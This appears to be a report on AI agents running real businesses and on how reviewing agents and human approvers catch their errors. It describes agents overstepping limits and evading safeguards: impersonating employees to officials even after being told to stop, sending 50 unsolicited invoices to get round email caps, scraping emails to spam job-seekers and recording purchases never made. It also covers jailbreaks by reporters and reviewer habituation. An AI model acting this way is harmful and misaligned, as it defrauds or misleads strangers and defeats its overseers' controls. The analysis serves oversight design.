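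The arithmetic is correct, but the contract is illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned the law, and the manager then cancelled the plan. The second agent's approval didn't help because neither agent had checked whether the contract was legal. Requiring a legal check for every new type of contract might have caught the problem, but a rule about discounts or margins would not have.

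Claudius was just as ready to go along with customers on other requests. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, Claudius replied that the manager would have had to approve the job anyway. In a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion, and Claudius believed it. It eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

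Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then moved from office snacks to businesses open to the public. It has a commercial interest in both their failures and their successes. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the company's main work is testing models for the leading AI companies before release, and failures attract attention to those tests. The start-up investor Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", which are easier to sell when the businesses succeed.

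In spring 2026, the company rented a café in Stockholm and put an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge of it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. Mona also arranged electricity and internet and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

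In the first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. Mona had sold one customer 300 free-coffee codes for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

Mona did much worse at ordering stock. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

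Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that old orders drop out of the model's context window, so the agent no longer has a record of placing them. This explains the repeated orders well, since ordering cups is sensible if there is no record of an earlier order. It explains the eggs less well, because the lack of a stove has nothing to do with earlier orders. Showing the agent a list of open orders before each purchase would be a simple remedy for the repeated orders.

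Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it thought officials would answer a person faster. When told to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. If the harness had added a fixed signature to every outgoing email, officials would at least have known that an agent was writing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that experiments like this waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

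### Sales, costs and a change of model

Reports over the following months show the café's money running out.

| Date in 2026 | Reported figures | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks after opening in mid-April | 44,000 kronor in sales | Gemini |
| May | More than $5,700 in sales since opening, less than $5,000 left | Gemini |
| June | 18,486 kronor left | GPT-5.5 |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Not stated |

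The May figures come from an AP story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human* (2026), which puts the café's original budget at just over $21,000. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. In both accounts, most of the money was gone within three months. AP notes that much of it went on one-time set-up costs, so the fall in cash is not the same as a trading loss.

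Sales are a better guide to how the café was doing. More than four fifths of the sales AP reported in May came in the first two weeks, when the café averaged about $330 a day. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the agent's tokens cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100. Some of the early customers were probably curious about the AI and did not come back.

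By June, Andon Labs had switched the agent, Mona, from Gemini to GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, told Nextgov/FCW that Mona used to be relaxed but now counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. When the reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there were none because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Closer monitoring had evidently not kept the café stocked, although Mona had little money left and may have been trying to save.

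Nextgov/FCW also describes an event for 150 people that Mona booked without telling the staff, and a delivery that arrived at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let it in. It isn't clear which model made these mistakes, though PYMNTS mentions a 5 a.m. delivery during the first two weeks that could be the same one. Of these trials, the café comes closest to comparing two models in one business, but the novelty wore off and the cash ran down at the same time as the model changed.

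### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' other public business is a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, which opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of August. It chose the stock, which includes books, games and candles. Within weeks, Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported on its excess purchases.

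By mid-September, $60,000 remained and revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens, SFGate reported after a visit, as quoted by Slashdot. The shop was losing about $7,000 a month. At that rate the money would run out in spring 2027, with almost two years left on the lease, though the early months probably included some one-time costs. Retail is difficult for people too, and Andon Labs has no similar human-managed shop for comparison. The local news site SFist doubts that the shop was ever meant to succeed, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except marketing.

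In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

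This is the same weakness as the café's repeated orders, but it is harder to notice because anyone in the room can see ten deliveries of cups, while a policy that nobody applies leaves no trace unless someone remembers it. A program could compare clock-in times with the policy every week without relying on anyone's memory.

Accounts differ on how much the agent, Luna, decides on its own. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, lists orders and schedule changes that no person approved in advance. SFGate's reporter writes that people still have to confirm Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI held a checklist. Carson's description deserves more weight than a language model's description of its own independence. Both descriptions could be partly right if Luna orders greeting cards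 without approval but needs a person's agreement to dismiss anyone.

Carson also said Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking for someone to remove it. The clerk can see that it is not a coaster. When Mona suggested cooking eggs in a high-speed oven, the baristas in Stockholm knew that they would explode. In both businesses, employees examine many of the agent's instructions before carrying them out, though nobody designed this as a check. A fleet that passes such instructions to another agent loses that protection.

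### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an August 2026 trial with almost no such protection. Seven agents, each running on a different model, received $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address and an account with the payment service Stripe. They had 72 hours and a one-sentence instruction to make as much money as they could.

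| Result for all seven agents | |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | 27,053 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |
| Invoices to strangers | $12,431 |
| Money spent from the accounts | About $360 |
| Cost of running the models | About $2,800 |

One agent had $5 in revenue, which it had paid itself. Almost all the agents chose to spend most of the time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages, sent 20 messages and got no reply.

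The agent on Grok 4.5 sold a CV-rewriting service. It collected about 780 email addresses from public threads on the forum Hacker News where people had posted that they were looking for work, including 373 from one thread. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Zero revenue after three days is weak evidence that agents can't run a business, because a capable person might also earn nothing from a new company in that time. The emails and invoices are more informative, but they don't show how often agents would behave this way, since each model had one run and the instruction included no rules about contacting strangers. Still, a company could easily give an agent an equally loose instruction.

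### An invoice as a way round an email limit

Most of the invoices came from the agent on Qwen 3.8. It had set up a service that audited publicly available code, and it emailed the code's owners free reports to promote a paid version. When it reached its email provider's limit, it bought a subscription with another provider and sent 113 more emails before that provider blocked it too.

The agent then noticed that Stripe emails the customer whenever someone issues an invoice. These emails did not count towards its limit and were likely to arrive. In its recorded reasoning, it called invoices a delivery mechanism "I fully control" and asked whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. It decided that the recipients were potential customers because they had already received a free audit, and that invoicing them for the paid version was "a legitimate sales action". It sent 50 invoices for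 between $49 and $599, a total of $12,350.

The argument wrongly treats an invoice as another kind of sales email. A sales email offers work, while an invoice claims that the recipient owes money for it. None of the recipients had ordered the paid audit, and the agent had not done the work. The agent had contacted them before with the free report, but that did not mean they owed it money. The agent on Grok 4.5 used the same workaround after reaching its own limit and sent invoices for $81.

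This reasoning was recorded before the agent acted, and the invoices followed from it. That makes it better evidence of what led to the behaviour than the confession of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which came after the deletion. Even so, a model's written reasoning may leave things out.

A spending ceiling would not have helped, because issuing an invoice cost the agent almost nothing. The email limits failed because each covered only one provider's service, and the agent could move to another. A limit in the harness on the number of strangers contacted across all services would have been harder to get round. An even simpler rule for invoices, having the software refuse any that didn't match an order the customer had accepted, would have blocked all 50.

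Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent when recipients complained, and voided every invoice. The invoices averaged $247. If one recipient had paid, a company that looked only at revenue might have counted the payment as its first sale. The firm published the full traces, so outsiders can check its account.

### Newer models and the search for a success

Agents have become better at some parts of running a shop. Claudius sourced products and set prices much more reliably in the second phase. Agents may also have become harder to trick. In 2025, Claudius believed an unsupported claim about a vote. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 test with about 25 journalists at the magazine Fortune, in which another Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. However, the tricks and set-ups were different in the two cases.

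Agents still have trouble keeping track of ongoing work. The agent in the Fortune test had to buy supplies for a conference. Handling dozens of requests at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. The false records were more dangerous than the lost orders, because anyone who read them would have thought the job was done. An item should count as bought only when the supplier confirms the order.

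The vending machine at Anthropic is the best candidate for a success. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that after six months it had done so well that it became boring, and that humans probably could not do much better. Anthropic's figures support part of this, with loss-making weeks largely disappearing. But Anthropic also says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, from stocking shelves to getting them out of trouble with customers. Its account doesn't show whether the machine is still profitable after paying for that help and for the tokens. At the San Francisco shop, the tokens cost more than the revenue.

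Petersson also has a commercial interest in what he praises. In September 2026, while both of its public businesses were still losing money, Andon Labs announced a preview of Pion, a product that lets other companies hand their operations to its agents. There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent-run business making a lasting profit after all its costs.

Petersson says that agents do best in simple operations, and that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, employees and officials. A company trying this could start with a job as limited as running the vending machine, where the agent chooses from known suppliers, collects payment before it orders and needs a person to release the money.

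## Agents that check other agents' work

If a company can't have a person read every forecast or report, it can have another agent do it. Anthropic tried this in its shop with a managing agent, which approved most of the requests it received. How well other designs work depends largely on how often the reviewing agent makes the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, a second agent criticises the first agent's work and the first agent revises it. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, summarises a talk by Clement Pang, who builds software for running large numbers of agents. In Pang's system, one agent questions the user and writes a specification, and another only criticises the specification. Pang also said that agents who reviewed code without seeing the discussion behind it regularly spotted an option the author had missed. This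 is a developer's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the discussion may contain the assumption that misled the author.

A judge gives a verdict on each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. Its verdicts are easier to count and test than a critic's findings, but a critic can find faults that nobody thought to list.

In a vote, several agents do the same task separately and a program picks the most common answer. This works for a single figure, such as next year's power cost, but not for a whole report, because no two reports will match. In any of these designs, a company can also run the reviewer on a different model from the author's, hoping the two will make different mistakes.

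### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose five agents each calculate the lowest price per pallet that covers the warehouse company's costs, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. The first term covers the ten ways in which exactly three of the five can be wrong, the second covers the five ways in which four can be wrong, and the last covers all five. The true risk is lower still, because three wrong agents win the vote only if they give the same wrong price.

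Now suppose that on 1% of jobs, all the agents misread the instructions in the same way. The vote is then wrong on at least 1% of jobs, however many agents vote. In the table, each agent is still wrong 5% of the time overall, and its other errors are independent.

| Agents | All errors independent | Shared misreading on 1% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
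| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

Increasing the number of voting agents from five to thirteen makes the vote about a thousand times less likely to be wrong if all errors are independent, but barely helps if the agents share a misreading.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the optimistic case for voting. It comes from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. The system splits a job into small actions, has five agents perform each one, and groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000". If the largest group contains less than 60% of the answers, the system calls more agents, up to 13. The paper reports that cheap models, each wrong 5% of the time, together make 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the target of the Six Sigma method of quality control in manufacturing.

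This figure rests on an explicit assumption that the agents' errors are independent. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the models always fail together. They also give a formula for correlated errors, which treats the agents as a single agent in a share r of cases and as independent in the rest. If p is the error rate of one agent, the vote is wrong at a rate of at most

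(1 − r) × (error rate with independent errors) + r × p

When r is 0.08 and p is 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%. Five agents are then wrong about 0.51% of the time instead of 0.12%. Thirteen are wrong about 0.4% of the time, or about 4,000 errors per million instead of 3.4.

The paper nevertheless puts the highest tolerable correlation for 11 agents at about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake. At 0.99, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, so the vote would hardly improve on a single agent. By the same formula, 13 agents would be sure to meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

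The reported error rates don't support the assumption either, because the paper's appendix derives them from the formula for independent errors. The stopping rule is also a problem, because three out of five agents with the same wrong answer would make exactly 60% and end the vote before any others joined.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share. They say voting failed in their tests only when a task was ambiguous or required specialist knowledge that no agent had. Such tasks are common in financial modelling.

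### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 810 questions and both are wrong on about 10, so their results match on 82% of questions. Suppose that both are actually wrong on 55 questions. Both are then right on 855, and their results match on 91%. Error consistency divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible:

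(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a value of 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same questions.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but these are less dangerous for a company than identical ones. Comparing two forecasts reveals a problem if one agent doubles the salaries and the other leaves out payroll tax, but not if both double the salaries. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), therefore counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

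The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

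### Better models share more errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. (This is not the team that compared 260 set-ups of agents.) On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

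Goel and colleagues found the same trend among more than 130 models, according to The Decoder. Both groups used mostly multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible-looking option, so agreement on open-ended work may be lower.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves by accepting wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. An agent that revises whatever its reviewer rejects can therefore make its work worse if the reviewer is the weaker model.

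Newer measurements suggest that a large panel adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. This resembles checking whether a source supports a claim. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

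9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding judges raises this number toward a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. The correlation can be higher. It was 0.59 for rough numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), so 30 estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

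*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the models' vote often failed to pick the correct answer. The table compares votes with the best single model in that test and in Kohli's three question sets.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
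|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence support another? First collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. But a company can often find a good reviewer by testing several models on past work.

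Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can't be right when every model is wrong. Among 67 models, all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have exceeded 94.8%. (An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure.)

A company can't calculate this ceiling by comparing reviewers two at a time. Suppose three reviewers each miss four of eight errors, and any two of them have two missed errors in common. There may be one error that all three miss, or there may be none. The pairwise comparisons are the same in both cases, so the company has to test the whole panel together.

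Choosing varied models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels of varied models gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

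Approval also doesn't have to depend on a majority vote. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. Losses were about 16% lower than with a simple majority when the number of approvals required depended on how serious each kind of mistake was. The warehouse company could, for example, hold back a forecast if any of five reviewers objects. If each reviewer independently objects to 2% of good forecasts, this rule would hold back about 10% of good forecasts, and it would still pass any error that all five miss.

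### A judge with 109 criteria

The judge in MBABench-2.0 shows how well an AI reviewer can do with a precise rubric. It runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and grades 109 of the benchmark's 129 criteria. Poeltl and colleagues first tested it on a pair of prepared workbooks for each of the 109 criteria, one that clearly met the criterion and one that definitely violated it in a way that was not trivial to spot. The judge graded all 218 workbooks three times, and 98.2% of the 654 verdicts were correct. It raised one false alarm and missed the violation in 11 of the 327 verdicts on violating workbooks (3.4%).

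The researchers then compared the judge with experts on 12 workbooks that agents had built. The judge was right in 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts, but it missed 11.1% of the violations. These percentages imply about 220 violations, of which the judge missed about 25. A judge that approved everything would have been right 81% of the time, so the share of missed violations is more informative than the overall accuracy.

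Repeating the review can help with this kind of error. On the prepared examples, the majority verdict from three gradings was right for 217 of the 218 workbooks (99.5%). Voting worked well because most of the judge's errors did not recur when it graded the same workbook again.

When Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 workbooks with a stronger judge, Fable 5.1, the scores were on average 1.9 points lower than the Sol judge's. In 60% of the cases where the two judges disagreed, Fable reported a violation and Sol didn't. Some of the additional violations were probably real, given how many Sol had missed, though a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

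The Fable judge also did not favour workbooks built by an agent running on Fable. That agent trailed GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points under the Sol judge and by 11.6 under the Fable judge, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. Goel and colleagues' judges did favour models similar to themselves, but they had to decide from their own knowledge whether an answer was right. Many of the criteria in MBABench-2.0 concern features that a judge can check in the workbook, such as hidden rows or missing units, so a belief shared by the judge and the agent is less likely to mislead the judge.

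A program, not the judge, checks the final answers against known solutions. The 96.4% therefore doesn't measure how well the judge would detect that an agent had misread its instructions.

### When every reviewer receives the same mistake

Different models may also fail together because they receive the same faulty input. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) tested this in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, a study for the newsletter Future Shock, which also published it. They wrote small tasks in arithmetic, constraints, data extraction and tool use, then planted errors in them. Eight "routes", each a particular model from a particular provider, tried to repair the errors. In one condition, all eight received the same faulty version of a task. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same faulty pool.

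| Result for 1,677 tasks | Separate draws | Same faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of routes that failed to repair the error | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Tasks on which at least half the routes failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

The average hardly changed, but the number of tasks that no route repaired rose from 77 to 117. A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would miss this increase.

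Zinner and Beacon Bot make clear that the evidence is weak. The study did not meet its own standard for confirming the result. The researchers weighted the tasks differently from their plan and skipped a check, due before data collection, that the study would have failed. They made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis. The main analysis found more clustering of failed repairs, but no clear change in the clustering of failures to notice the error or of wrong final answers. Some repairs counted as failed may have been useful, because a route had to supply the correction in an exact format.

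Their earlier study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), seems to contradict the work on correlated errors. Across 27,842 questions, the typical CAPA value between two models was 0.498, but the typical correlation fell to −0.018 once the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty. They conclude that models mostly fail together because some questions are hard. In Kohli's experiment, by contrast, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

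The two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, whereas Zinner and Beacon Bot estimated it from the models' own results, so a question that misleads most models counts as hard in their study even if people find it easy. An error gets through whether the author and the reviewer share a false belief or both find the task too hard, so the distinction hardly matters to a company.

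### What a reviewer catches

A reviewing agent is most useful when it can point to something anyone can check, such as a broken formula, a missing unit or a citation that matches no publication. In mathematics, for example, a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that many mathematicians now have a model check their papers before posting them. Counterexamples undermined a central claim in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. AI review may explain the drop, although the later figure represents only two papers.

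AI reviewers are less reliable when a verdict depends on what specialists consider normal. An audit using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 supposed major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of them were the AI's own mistakes. In one case, the AI objected to a claim that simulations matched observations. An astrophysicist found the claim generous but supported, and said the AI's correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Specialists examined only a few of the 872 supposed errors, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

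Studies of AI peer review have had mixed results. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study of 1,404 conference papers in which eight models together failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. These findings are compatible because a review can be better overall and still miss points that a person would raise. The second study also measured the models against human reviewers, who may be wrong themselves.

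When the models in that study read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with the human ratings. A company that uses several reviewers should therefore collect all their comments before letting any reviewer see the others' comments.

### What outside evidence adds

A reviewer tends to share the author's errors when both have to interpret the same sentence or rely on the same professional knowledge. In those cases, giving the reviewer more evidence can matter more than another round of review. Suppose agents produce 100 wrong forecasts, 72 of them through misreadings or poor judgment, as in MBABench-2.0. Suppose also, using invented catch rates, that a reviewer who sees only the workbook catches 25% of those 72 and 90% of the other 28. It misses about 57 wrong forecasts, 54 of which contain misreadings or poor judgment. A reviewer that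 caught all of the other 28 would find only three more. If access to contracts, bills and past forecasts raised the catch rate for misreadings and poor judgment from 25% to 60%, the reviewer would find about 25 more.

An agent checking another agent's work needs evidence that doesn't come from that work. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) describes an imaginary company whose agents connect online shops to accounting software. The agents copy a published example that wrongly records sales tax as revenue, and they take the expected results for their tests from the same example, so every test passes. Spreadsheet checks that compare a forecast with its own inputs have the same weakness. Comparing the entries with accounting rules from another source could expose the error. For software, the independent source can be a test oracle, such as the GCC compiler.

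A second source doesn't always help more than a second model. In the earlier Future Shock study, changing the source of evidence produced less independent failures than replacing one model endpoint with another. Replacing the endpoint changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. A second source also adds little if it repeats the first.

The warehouse company could give its reviewer the original request, the supplier's current tariff and last year's electricity bill, but withhold the modelling agent's explanation until the reviewer has written its first comments. The reviewer could then notice both a price that is a year out of date and a correct price applied to the wrong months. The company could measure how often the reviewer catches such errors by testing it on old forecasts whose errors employees have already found.

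## Human approval and legal responsibility

An agent can review every workbook a fleet produces, but a person can't. Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each deliver one workbook a day, and its only reviewer can read three. The reviewer sees 7.5% of the work. If four of the 40 workbooks are faulty, three picked at random include at least one of them only about 28% of the time:

1 − (36 × 35 × 34) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.28

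A 95% chance of finding at least one faulty workbook would require reading 21 workbooks a day, which would take seven reviewers. On average, about half of the faulty workbooks would still go out unread.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The reviewer can do much better by choosing what to read. Suppose three of the 40 workbooks set prices in contracts that the company can't change, and a fault in one costs $50,000. The other 37 feed internal plans that someone can correct later, and a fault in one costs $1,000. If a tenth of each kind is faulty, the company loses $18,700 a day on average without review.

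| What the reviewer reads | Average loss if the reviewer catches every fault | If the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Three workbooks at random | $17,300 | $18,000 |
| The three contract workbooks | $3,700 | $11,200 |

Reviewers find the same number of faulty workbooks under both plans, but under the second they find the expensive ones. That advantage depends on sorting the workbooks correctly, because each contract workbook that someone mislabels as an internal plan and nobody reads adds $5,000 to the average daily loss.

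Random samples are still useful for measuring how often the agents are wrong. A reviewer who reads three random workbooks a day will have read 60 after 20 working days. If six were faulty, the true share of faulty workbooks is probably between 5% and 20%. A company that reads only its contract workbooks learns nothing about the rest, so it makes sense to reserve some reading time for a random sample.

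Actions can be sorted the same way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks actions on a prohibited list, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. How an action is sorted depends on whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do. At the warehouse company, the gate could block deletions of the live database, let agents draft quotes freely, and require a manager's approval before an agent signs a contract.

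### What people catch

Human approval catches faulty work only if the reviewer notices the fault. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials of scientific peer review, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little.

People do somewhat better when they judge single actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than its task allowed. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each action as it came up. Together they saw 238 overreaching actions and approved 96 (40%).

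Another group wrote permission rules in advance. In the first 94 submissions that met the study's criteria, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). The rules group had only 16 people at that stage. Still, the result counts against replacing approval with rules, at least if ordinary users write them.

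Financial documents are harder to judge. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), three experienced loan reviewers examined 132 financial PDFs in which an AI tool had altered the identity details. Nobody had told them about the alterations. They raised concerns justified by the alterations in 14 of the documents (10.6%). All 14 involved identifiers that didn't match, and none of the visual cues the reviewers reported revealed an edit.

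These were forgeries rather than honest mistakes. The sample of reviewers was tiny, and the researchers work for a company that sells fraud detection. But the pattern fits the incorrect workbooks described earlier, which also looked finished.

Developers have the same difficulty with code. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code from agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Only 2% found reviewing such code generally unproblematic.

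*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewing agents on bugs that people had found before the code went in and bugs that surfaced later. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 64.2% of the bugs people had missed, but missed 20.4% of those people had found. The benchmark gives the two groups equal weight, so people's score of 50% is a result of its design, not a measurement of how many bugs they catch. On the same weighting, the agent caught 71.9%, and people and the agent together would have caught about 82%.

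AI can also make a person's own analysis worse. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet introduced an AI platform. The affected analysts' forecasts became less accurate. Forecasts by a statistical program showed no significant decline, so the researchers attribute the drop to how the analysts processed the information rather than to the information itself. One possibility they consider is that analysts used AI to finish reports faster without properly reviewing the content.

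### When approval becomes a formality

*Habituation* means that people pay less attention to something the more often they meet it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for it in human reviews of code written by agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approvals rose most tended to have the largest drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56).

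The paper favours habituation over justified trust, arguing that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code as deeply. This is not quite convincing, because the number of comments also depends on how many faults the code has. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. The paper itself doesn't fully exclude justified trust.

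Users' accounts give clearer evidence of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. One refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the intended limits. Refusing a request therefore protects a system only if permissions also block other ways of getting the same result.

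Some users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often approval prevents damage, since nobody files a report when it does.

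Even an informative prompt can mislead a reviewer who sees one action at a time. An agent may be allowed to export a customer list and to email a supplier, but not to email the list to the supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an interface that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence, instead of listing the same facts chronologically.

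### How much to send to a person

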